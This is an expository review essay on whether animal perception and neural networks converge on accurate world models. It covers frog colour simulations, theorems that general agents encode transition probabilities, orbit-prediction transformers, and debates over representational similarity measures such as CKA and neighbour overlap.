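Physics constrains the eye as a whole less tightly. Land and Fernald describe ten ways of forming an image. Scallops use a curved mirror behind the retina, and shrimps and lobsters use thousands of tiny square mirror boxes, a design that has probably evolved only once. Even an obvious improvement may never evolve. The nautilus, a relative of the octopus, has a large eye with muscles and an adjustable pupil but no lens, so its vision is dim and very blurred. Almost any blob of jelly behind the pupil would help, but the nautilus lineage has not evolved one in half a billion years, whereas the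 eyes in the simulations evolved lenses in about a hundred generations.

Some species also lack whole senses that others have, such as the echolocation of bats and dolphins and the magnetic sense of migratory birds, which Bosch and colleagues mention. Echolocation is rare for a fairly clear physical reason. The call weakens as it spreads out, and the echo weakens again on its way back, so the intensity of the echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance. To double its range, a bat has to call with 16 times the energy, even ignoring the sound the air absorbs. Animals don't have to produce sunlight, so echolocation is most worthwhile where there is little light, as it is for bats at night and for dolphins in murky water.

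Distantly related species that take up the same task can converge in detail. In 2010 two research teams reported that prestin, a protein that helps the inner ear amplify sound, had changed in very similar ways in dolphins and echolocating bats. Land mammals, which hear lower-pitched sounds, don't share most of those changes. These bats therefore share changes with dolphins that many of their closer relatives lack, because both bats and dolphins use sound to echolocate.

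The magnetic sense is a harder case for Shepard. Researchers have good evidence for it in several migratory birds, sea turtles and some other animals, although they still disagree about which receptors are responsible. The Earth's magnetic field reaches every habitat, day and night, and its direction is stable over an animal's lifetime, so it is the kind of lasting, widespread fact that he expected evolution to build into minds. But the field carries no information about where food, predators or obstacles are. It is most useful to animals that travel far without landmarks, and no one has shown that most other species sense it. A regularity's presence everywhere is therefore not enough to explain which species sense it, because sensing it must also help the animal enough to justify the resources it requires.

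## Does acting well require an accurate model of the world?

Hoffman's simulations gave each organism a single payoff function, so it had only one use for what it perceived. Most animals have many needs, and a pool of water that suits one need may not suit another. Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh acknowledged this in 2012, but they saw "no principled reason why" extra goals should make perception more accurate. They left the question open until someone modelled it.

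### One set of percepts for many goals

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) address that question by imagining a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and hunts fly larvae in fresher ones. The pools come in eleven levels of saltiness, but the frog sees only two colours. With *grouped* colours, levels 4 to 8 look green and the other levels look red. With *ordered* colours, levels 1 to 6 look red and levels 7 to 11 look green.

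For laying eggs, let the payoffs from level 1 to level 11 be 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. For hunting, let them be 18, 20, 18, 12, 6 and 2, then 0 from level 7 up. A third need, such as killing parasites in very salty water, has the hunting payoffs in reverse order. The table gives the frog's average payoff if it always chooses the better colour for its current need.

| Need | Grouped colours | Ordered colours |
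|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Hunting larvae | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Killing parasites | 9.3 | 14.8 |
| Total | 36.3 | 38.5 |

Grouped colours are better for a frog that only lays eggs, and still better, by 26.9 to 23.7, for one that also hunts. They are worse for a frog with all three needs, because they make a pool with too little salt look the same as one with too much. Even a single need can depend on that difference, since an animal has to look for salt when it has too little and avoid it when it has too much.

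Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of colour schemes like these. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that randomly assigned red or green to each of eleven amounts of a resource. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices, always knowing which goal applied, and agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring. After 1,500 generations, the team checked whether the most common scheme was ordered. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible schemes are ordered. With one goal, 8% of the simulations ended with an ordered scheme, mostly because the most valuable amounts happened to lie near one end of the range. This share rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

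Just two goals could be enough to produce ordered colours if they were very different. When the two payoff curves shared half their area, 91% of simulations produced ordered colours, and when they shared a tenth, all of them did. The broad curves used in these simulations make this result less surprising. Two broad curves that overlap so little usually peak towards opposite ends, so a single dividing line between the peaks serves both goals.

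The argument assumes that percepts stay the same when goals change. If a pool looked different to a hungry frog and to one about to lay eggs, each appearance could suit one need without being accurate. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception changes with goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments had suggested that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when participants had another explanation for wearing the backpack. Psychologists still disagree about how much goals can affect perception, so the team presents its argument as conditional on the assumption that they don't.

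The argument also assumes that similar amounts have similar payoffs. Hoffman could reject this assumption, but Berke and colleagues point out that if similar amounts had unrelated payoffs, an organism would gain nothing from perceiving the amounts.

Berke and colleagues adopt Hoffman's definition of veridical perception, which Cohen had criticized in 2015, so that they can argue on Hoffman's terms. By that definition, the ordered colours are veridical because they preserve the order of the amounts. Having more goals changed which fact the colours conveyed but did not increase the amount of information. Both schemes divide the eleven amounts into a group of six and a group of five, so both carry 0.99 bits if all amounts are equally common.

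The philosopher Manolo Martínez had already argued in 2019 that usefulness can drive representations towards truth. In Hoffman's games, a single cue guides each choice, but Martínez argued that an organism that must combine several kinds of information to work out what is useful does best by first forming a picture of how things are.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Simulations cover only the cases that someone runs. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a more general result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They were responding to the view, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one.

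Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that never changes. They define a world model as a good approximation of these *transition probabilities*, which are enough to simulate the environment.

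A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

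An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a robot has a worn button that turns on a lamp with probability *P*. An observer who does not know *P* gives the robot the goal of pressing the button ten times and having the lamp come on either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot shows by its first move which option it is trying for. The table gives its chances if *P* is 0.3.

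| *r* | At most *r* | More than *r* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than *r* |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than *r* |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most *r* |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most *r* |

A perfect robot changes its choice at *r* = 3. It would do so only if *P* were between about 0.26 and 0.35, so the observer can estimate *P* without seeing the lamp. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose either option when *r* is 2 or 3, because the worse option is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The observer therefore learns less about *P* from this robot's choices.

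Richens and colleagues proved that this method can recover every transition probability, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 101, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, if δ is zero, and √(0.5/50), or 0.10, if δ is 0.5. A depth of 101 allows 50 presses, since the opening move takes one step and each press takes two (pressing the button and getting a result). The share of heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin also typically differs from one half by about 0.07.

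Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.99 must encode a probability of 0.5 to within 0.07 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 10,001. For rare events, however, the allowed error can exceed the probability itself. If the probability is 0.01, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is zero, the allowed error is 0.014, so the agent's choices need not reveal that the event ever happens.

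The team also proved that an agent with only immediate goals need not contain a world model of this kind. To light the lamp on the next press, a robot with two buttons only has to know which one is more likely to work. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Uexküll's tick is close to this case, since she mostly responds to one cue at a time.

### Do real agents meet the conditions?

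*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that the theorem assumes near-optimal performance over a wide range of tasks, whereas real agents do well at some and fail at others. A single badly learned transition can invalidate the guarantee, even if the agent rarely needs that transition. This is a fair objection to the guarantee, but the method seems to tolerate uneven agents. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the probabilities recovered from its choices were accurate on average. The average error fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth *n*.

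The original proof also requires an agent that never chooses at random and can see the environment's state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both requirements in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The proof for agents that randomize requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

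Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between lighting the lamp on one press and failing to light it on several presses in a row. With *P* = 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. A perfect robot would choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Those two choices alone imply that *P* is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

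The extension to partial observation is more puzzling because it covers environments in which all states look the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the real states, and that an agent with unlimited time can achieve them by moving at random. Only the agent's first decision matters, and it must know the odds to make that decision. It might achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

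*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea behind these theorems to the good-regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who concluded in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues find that theorem unconvincing, because it would count as a model even an agent that does the same thing in every state. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model. An agent with many goals in an unchanging environment needs to learn less. It can rely on the correlation between low barometer readings and bad weather without encoding which causes which, but this may fail if someone tampers with the barometer.

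### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes a list of states as given and defines goals in terms of that list, so it can't show that agents with different sensors would divide the world into the same states. A bee's goals may depend on whether a petal has an ultraviolet pattern, so petals with and without the pattern are different states for the bee. If a person's goals never depend on the pattern, both petals can belong to one state. The bee and the person could each have an accurate model of their own list of states.

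Cifuentes's result doesn't fill this gap because, as Cifuentes acknowledges, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer to what it observes. That case is more realistic for an animal, which has to learn from what it can sense. But natural selection acts on real outcomes whether or not the animal can detect them, so evolution could still favour animals whose behaviour fits facts they can't observe.

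Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model. They do not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, an engineer could infer a good deal about water from the shape of a fish's fin, even though the fish does not learn about water from that shape. Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that an intelligent agent has to work out its actions from an internal model.

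Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use the term for anything from a video generator to a rule for choosing actions. Zhu proposes a broad definition, close to the pragmatist view of Bosch and colleagues, under which a model has to capture only what is useful for its purpose. But Richens and colleagues require a model to include all the transition probabilities, and an agent could fall well short of that and still satisfy the middle claim.

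### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

If good performance always required a model of the underlying laws, a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly should have learned something like Newtonian mechanics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the next position in a series. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

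In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the sun and planets determine what happens next. A network that had learned this should treat two situations alike when those quantities are alike, even if their histories differ. To test this, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets, each with very few examples, in which the right answer was a simple function of those quantities. They then retrained a copy of the network on each dataset. The copies often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

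The team then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. Even when given some of the true forces as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and not on distance. When a simple method predicted the forces from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

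The team also asked three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to fill in missing forces, and the results were again mostly poor. The test was small, newer models have since overtaken these three, and the prompt did not say that the missing numbers were forces.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on records of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The move that a network rated most likely was nearly always legal. But when the team retrained one network to describe the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the same legal moves available. This suggests that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is enough for predicting a legal move.

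The orbit experiment shows that near-perfect performance on one task is poor evidence that a system has learned the law behind its data. It is not a counterexample to the theorem or to the middle claim. The network had one task, predicting the next position, and chose no actions. It also captured real regularities in how planets move, or its predictions would have failed.

### When networks do recover the law

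Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. The trained codes explained only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network couldn't apply an inverse-square law.

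Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to correct slightly wrong inputs. But a network given a long stretch of the orbit still did not use Newton's method.

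The deciding factor was how many past positions the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough to predict the next if the steps are short. With no force acting on it, a planet would repeat its last step, so any deviation is due to a force. In the team's simulated data, a planet 1 unit from the sun ends each step about 0.04 units closer to the sun than if it had repeated the previous step. At 2 units, the difference is about 0.01, a quarter as much.

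The team then checked how accurately a simple formula could read different quantities from each network's internal states.

| Positions the network could see | Variation in force explained | Variation in the shape of the orbit explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network given two positions computed something very close to Newton's gravitational force. The one given 100 fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it, as Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained them. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others.

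This is awkward for the strong claim, since two successful networks of the same type came to rely on different regularities in the same orbits. Both regularities are real, so neither network had a false picture of the world. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the force law would cope better in unfamiliar situations. For example, a spacecraft firing its engines doesn't follow a fixed ellipse. If they are right, a wider range of tasks would favour Newton's description, so a defender of the strong claim could attribute the difference between the networks to the narrow task.

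### Does adding tasks make representations alike?

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, directly tested the effect of adding tasks. The world was a map of 5,075 real cities. Instead of the map, the networks received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometry questions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three.

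Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, and angle questions produced a curved surface. Training on two tasks made the arrangements much more alike, even between networks that had no task in common. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average for pairs with no shared task levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers Park examined. Nearly all the single-task networks had also learned their tasks well, so the greater similarity came from the variety of tasks rather than from success alone. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that each new task reduces the number of representations that work.

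However, a network with a shared map does not necessarily use it for every task. Park trained one network on all seven tasks and then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in other tasks when it learned about them from angle questions, but only for distances when it learned about them from distance questions.

Adding goals therefore addresses part of Hoffman's case. Selection for payoffs alone can produce percepts that preserve real order, provided that the percepts stay fixed and payoffs change gradually. But adding goals can't address the claim that space and objects are the wrong vocabulary for describing reality, because Berke and colleagues' ordered amounts, the theorem's states and Park's map were all in place before any system began to learn.

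Deciding between the strong claim and the Umwelt view also requires knowing whether different systems' goals depend on the same facts, not just how many goals they have. Park's networks became more alike on tasks that all depended on where the cities were. A bee and a bat both need to know where the tree trunk is, but many of the bee's other goals depend on the colours of petals, which a bat can't detect by echolocation.

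## Do neural networks trained on different data arrive at the same representation?

If the strong claim is true, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should represent the world similarly. Researchers have compared hundreds of networks since 2024 to test this, but they disagree about the answer, largely because they measure similarity differently.

### Shared neighbours and overall layout

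To score how similarly two networks represent the same items, a researcher finds each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, divides the number of neighbours that both networks share by *k*, and averages over all items. Suppose two networks each place the same six items along a line, and *k* is 2.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
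| Rose | 0 | 5 | tulip, parrot | tulip, parrot | 2 |
| Tulip | 1 | 4 | rose, parrot | rose, parrot | 2 |
| Parrot | 3 | 2 | tulip, gull | tulip, gull | 2 |
| Gull | 5 | 0 | parrot, tulip | parrot, tulip | 2 |
| Bus | 10 | 10 | lorry, gull | lorry, rose | 1 |
| Lorry | 11 | 11 | bus, gull | bus, rose | 1 |

The networks share 10 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.83. With so few items, chance would produce a fairly high score. If network B had arranged the items at random, each neighbour in A would also be a neighbour in B with probability *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. That probability is 2/5, or 0.4, here, but it falls to 10/1,023, just under 0.01, with 1,024 items and *k* = 10.

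Neighbour overlap hardly reflects the biggest difference between these two networks, which is that the flowers are farthest from the vehicles in A, while the birds are farthest from them in B. Measures of overall geometry do reflect it because they use all the distances. The correlation between the 15 distances in A and the corresponding 15 in B is only 0.62.

The most common measure of this kind is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. A researcher tabulates how similar every pair of items is in each network, subtracts the averages, and calculates how close the two tables are to being proportional. A score of 1 means the two arrangements of items are identical apart from rotation and scale. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which items differ most, so it mainly reflects the broad layout.

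### The measurements that started the debate

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks that differed in design, training objective and data. Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly than networks that did badly. The team then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision networks represented as similar.

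Even so, the scores only reached 0.16, so the networks shared 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or reflects major differences. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the mismatch probably came from information missing from the captions. Among the vision networks, the CLIP models, which had learned from pictures paired with text, matched language models best. They matched less well after further training to sort pictures into categories, so the training goal also affected the match.

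### Why larger networks score higher

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers a network produces for each item. For two sets of purely random lists, the expected CKA score is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), where *d* is the width and *n* the number of items. With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. The score rises because CKA compares the two networks' tables of similarities between items. Long random lists hardly resemble one another, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and almost nothing elsewhere, which makes them look alike. Real representations are not random, so the effect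 on them is smaller. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours counted for each item, so it does not depend on width.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

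Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes by shuffling:

1. They find the best score over all pairs of layers.
2. They shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random picture, find the best score again, and repeat this many times.
3. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

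Suppose a small network scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.25, so the large network scored higher before correction because of its size.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before correction to 0.45 after it, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision networks more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

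Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random lists are a good guide to real networks. They suggest that wider networks may really be more alike because they have more room to keep different attributes apart. That may be so, but Gröger and colleagues made their correction by shuffling the networks' own representations, not by using random lists.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) raise a more specific objection in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They attribute the loss of the CKA trend to correcting the best score over all layers, because the threshold for that score rises with the complexity of the representations. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the networks or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall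 geometry is still an open question.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the neighbour scores themselves. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles simply because the collection contains nothing closer, and two networks can agree for that reason alone. In a larger collection, they might reasonably find different neighbours, with a vision network matching the car to one in the same pose and a language model matching its caption to one about the same make of car.

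The team kept the original 1,024 items and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. For each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that remained in the large collections were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove.

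Shi and colleagues reply that this drop is at least partly an effect of scale. Two maps of a country that disagree by about a kilometre on the position of every building will mostly agree on which ten towns are nearest to a given town, but hardly at all on which ten houses are nearest to a given house. Adding items to a collection while keeping *k* at 10 is like moving from towns to houses. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap stayed stable when *k* was always 1% of the collection.

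Scale can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. The fine detail of representations therefore matches far better between networks of the same kind than between vision networks and language models.

The trend that Huh and colleagues reported also depends on the size of the collection. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched vision networks better at *k* = 10, although they did when *k* was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but were less similar to vision networks than the original trend predicted. The trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction. The vision networks in this comparison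 were not improving, which may have limited the similarity, but the similarity levelled off with all four sizes of vision network that the team tried.

### Is a short caption to blame?

Koepke and colleagues tested whether missing detail in captions explains the gap between vision and language networks. They used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of categorized photographs. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, the CKA score between vision and language networks was 83–92% of the score between two vision networks. On a stricter measure, which compares how all the distances rank from shortest to longest, the corresponding figure was only 51–58%. The team concludes that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organize the details differently, and compares them to organisms with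 overlapping Umwelten.

Some of the team's own figures fit this conclusion less well. If the networks agreed on categories but disagreed on details, their similarity should be much lower within a category than between categories. Within categories, the similarity between vision and language networks was 77–85% of that between two vision networks. When each category was averaged, their similarity was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. So, relative to pairs of vision networks, vision and language networks agreed about as well within categories as between them.

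Other work does support the distinction. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) sorted items into clusters and compared, under similar conditions, how networks arranged the clusters' centres and how they arranged the items within a cluster. The arrangement of the centres matched substantially better across networks. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for most of the agreement.

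### Three descriptions of the same similarity

Gröger and colleagues describe the remaining agreement between networks as local, and Koepke and colleagues describe it as coarse. Both words fit the same measurement, which compares each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, or about the nearest 1%. It is local because it ignores items farther away, and coarse because the nearest 1% can include a whole category. "Coarse" is the better description, because the overlap falls sharply when neighbourhoods become really small. Shuffling could not have revealed this, because it tests only whether a score exceeds chance, and an overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is still thousands of times the chance level.

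In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that both descriptions miss the important distinction. They point out that neighbour overlap records only which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. They therefore looked for a measure of overall layout that ignores distances, and chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two networks score well if their trees contain the same links.

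After the shuffling correction, this score rose with the networks' ability, much as neighbour overlap did. You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. At a strict setting, where a 1% difference cuts the weight to 37%, less than 6% of each score remained. Better networks also no longer agreed much more than weaker ones, which is more telling than the drop in scores because any strict test lowers scores. The team concludes that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and overall, but much less on the distances between them.

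The claim about overall layout is doubtful. In the example of six items, the trees share four of their five links, but the fifth is the only one that connects the vehicles to the other items. It runs from the gull to the bus in network A and from the rose to the bus in network B. Shi and colleagues prove that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the networks they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap at *k* = 1.

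The claim about distances is better supported, and Shi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for it. They prove that, in a simple model, two learners with different training objectives can learn the same relation but stretch it differently, so the distances have the same order in both but different sizes. Networks that didn't meet the model's assumptions sometimes behaved differently.

None of these results shows that networks arrive at one shared representation. There is little evidence so far that they would if they were better, because better language models have not agreed more closely with vision networks on fine detail. However, Gröger's and You's teams tested language models from families that first appeared in 2022 or 2023, and these models are now far behind the best. Newer studies also often still use small collections. For example, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does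 It Mean?* (2026) uses 1,024 pairs from each of four sets of captions, with *k* = 10.

### The few dimensions that vision networks share

A picture and its caption contain different information, so comparing vision networks with one another is a fairer test of the strong claim.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, broke down the representations of dozens of vision networks into more than 200,000 dimensions. The networks differed in their random starting weights, designs or training tasks. The researchers measured how well they could predict each dimension from the other networks' responses to the same photographs. Most dimensions were peculiar to one network, but a small number appeared in nearly all the networks. These shared dimensions were also the easiest to predict from brain scans of eight people looking at the photographs.

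Chen and Bonner then removed all but the five or ten most widely shared dimensions from each network. On a standard measure, the networks were still as similar to the human visual cortex as before, or slightly more so. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these resembled the brain much less, so the match with the brain depends on learning.

Brains and networks may have more than five or ten dimensions in common. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, found that different people's brains share a very large number of dimensions, most of which vary little from picture to picture. Standard similarity measures respond mainly to the few that vary most, so a network could lack nearly all the others and still get the same score as one that had them.

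In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 vision networks and 22,248 photographs of objects to find out what the shared dimensions represent. They reduced each network's table of similarities to 50 dimensions, matched them with those of every other network, and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network typically gave a match of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below what was possible.

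Human raters then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension in a sample and judged what those pictures had in common. Among the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by a concept, such as animals or food, whether or not the pictures also looked alike. The raters could make no sense of 4% of these dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. But the shared dimensions did no more than the others to determine which pictures a network treated as similar.

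### What makes some networks more typical than others?

Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between how many dimensions a network shared and its design, its size or the amount of its training data. Accuracy at naming objects was also unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04 across 101 networks. By contrast, Huh and colleagues had found that better vision networks were more alike. But they measured ability on a wide range of tasks, and similarity by whether two networks gave an image the same nearest neighbours, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

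Mahner and colleagues take the lack of any such link as a sign that the shared dimensions are a general property of learned vision. That is plausible for the usual kinds of network, but some of the comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. In one comparison of nine networks, the training objective appeared to explain 38% of the variation in sharing, but the result was not statistically significant.

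The team examined 25 networks of one design, each trained on the same pictures to do a single task, such as removing noise or judging depth. These networks shared much less with other networks than the typical network did, and those trained to recognize objects or scenes shared the most of the 25. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of similar networks trained on varied objects. The common dimensions therefore depend on both a network's training data and its task. This fits the idea that varied tasks make networks alike, but it also fits the Umwelt view, since most vision networks have similar tasks.

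The comparison with living brains is just as ambiguous. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, and at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains and networks are alike because the same visual world shaped both. They also found that eight of nine networks given extra training to match human judgments of similarity had become more like other networks. This may be because the shared dimensions reflect the world and human judgments are a good guide to it, but we should expect the same result if the dimensions reflect a human way of dividing up the world.

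*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Most of the evidence linked larger or better models to a closer match with the brain. However, one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed after it controlled for width. Most of the studies predict brain activity from a weighted sum of a model's numbers, and a wider model supplies more numbers, which can improve the prediction.

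### Untrained networks that are more alike than trained ones

If networks become alike by learning about the world, they should be less alike before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense, and found that the models were more alike before training than after.

| | CKA | Neighbour overlap (*k* = 5) |
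|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them less similar. The CKA scores are not corrected for width, which could have inflated them, but neighbour overlap does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion. Untrained models may resemble each other because even a network with random multipliers tends to give similar numbers to similar inputs. Two problems that contain many of the same words can therefore get similar numbers in different untrained models.

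The result is a good reason to compare any similarity score with that of untrained networks, but it doesn't show that the trained models learned nothing in common. Training may have replaced an arrangement based on wording with one based on meaning, which different models could share less closely. With 800 problems, an overlap of 0.435 is still about 70 times the chance level. In vision, by contrast, Mahner and colleagues' untrained networks scored close to the minimum. A common design also poorly explains the similarity between vision and language networks, because a photograph's pixels have little in common with the words of its caption.

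Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, with CKA scores of 0.897 and 0.830. The strong claim predicts the reverse. The CKA scores themselves mean little, because with only about 200 problems in each group, random vectors as wide as most of these models' representations would score above 0.9. But neighbour overlap was also higher on the problems that most models got wrong, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on the problems they solved, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve them.

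### Photographs that people chose and text that people wrote

The networks in these comparisons learned mainly from photographs or text made by people. Photographers choose their subjects and usually put them in the middle of the frame. Caption writers name what other people would notice, using categories their language already has. Networks trained on pictures and on text may therefore share the categories "dog" and "lorry" either because the world contains dogs and lorries, or because people photograph and write about them as separate kinds of thing.

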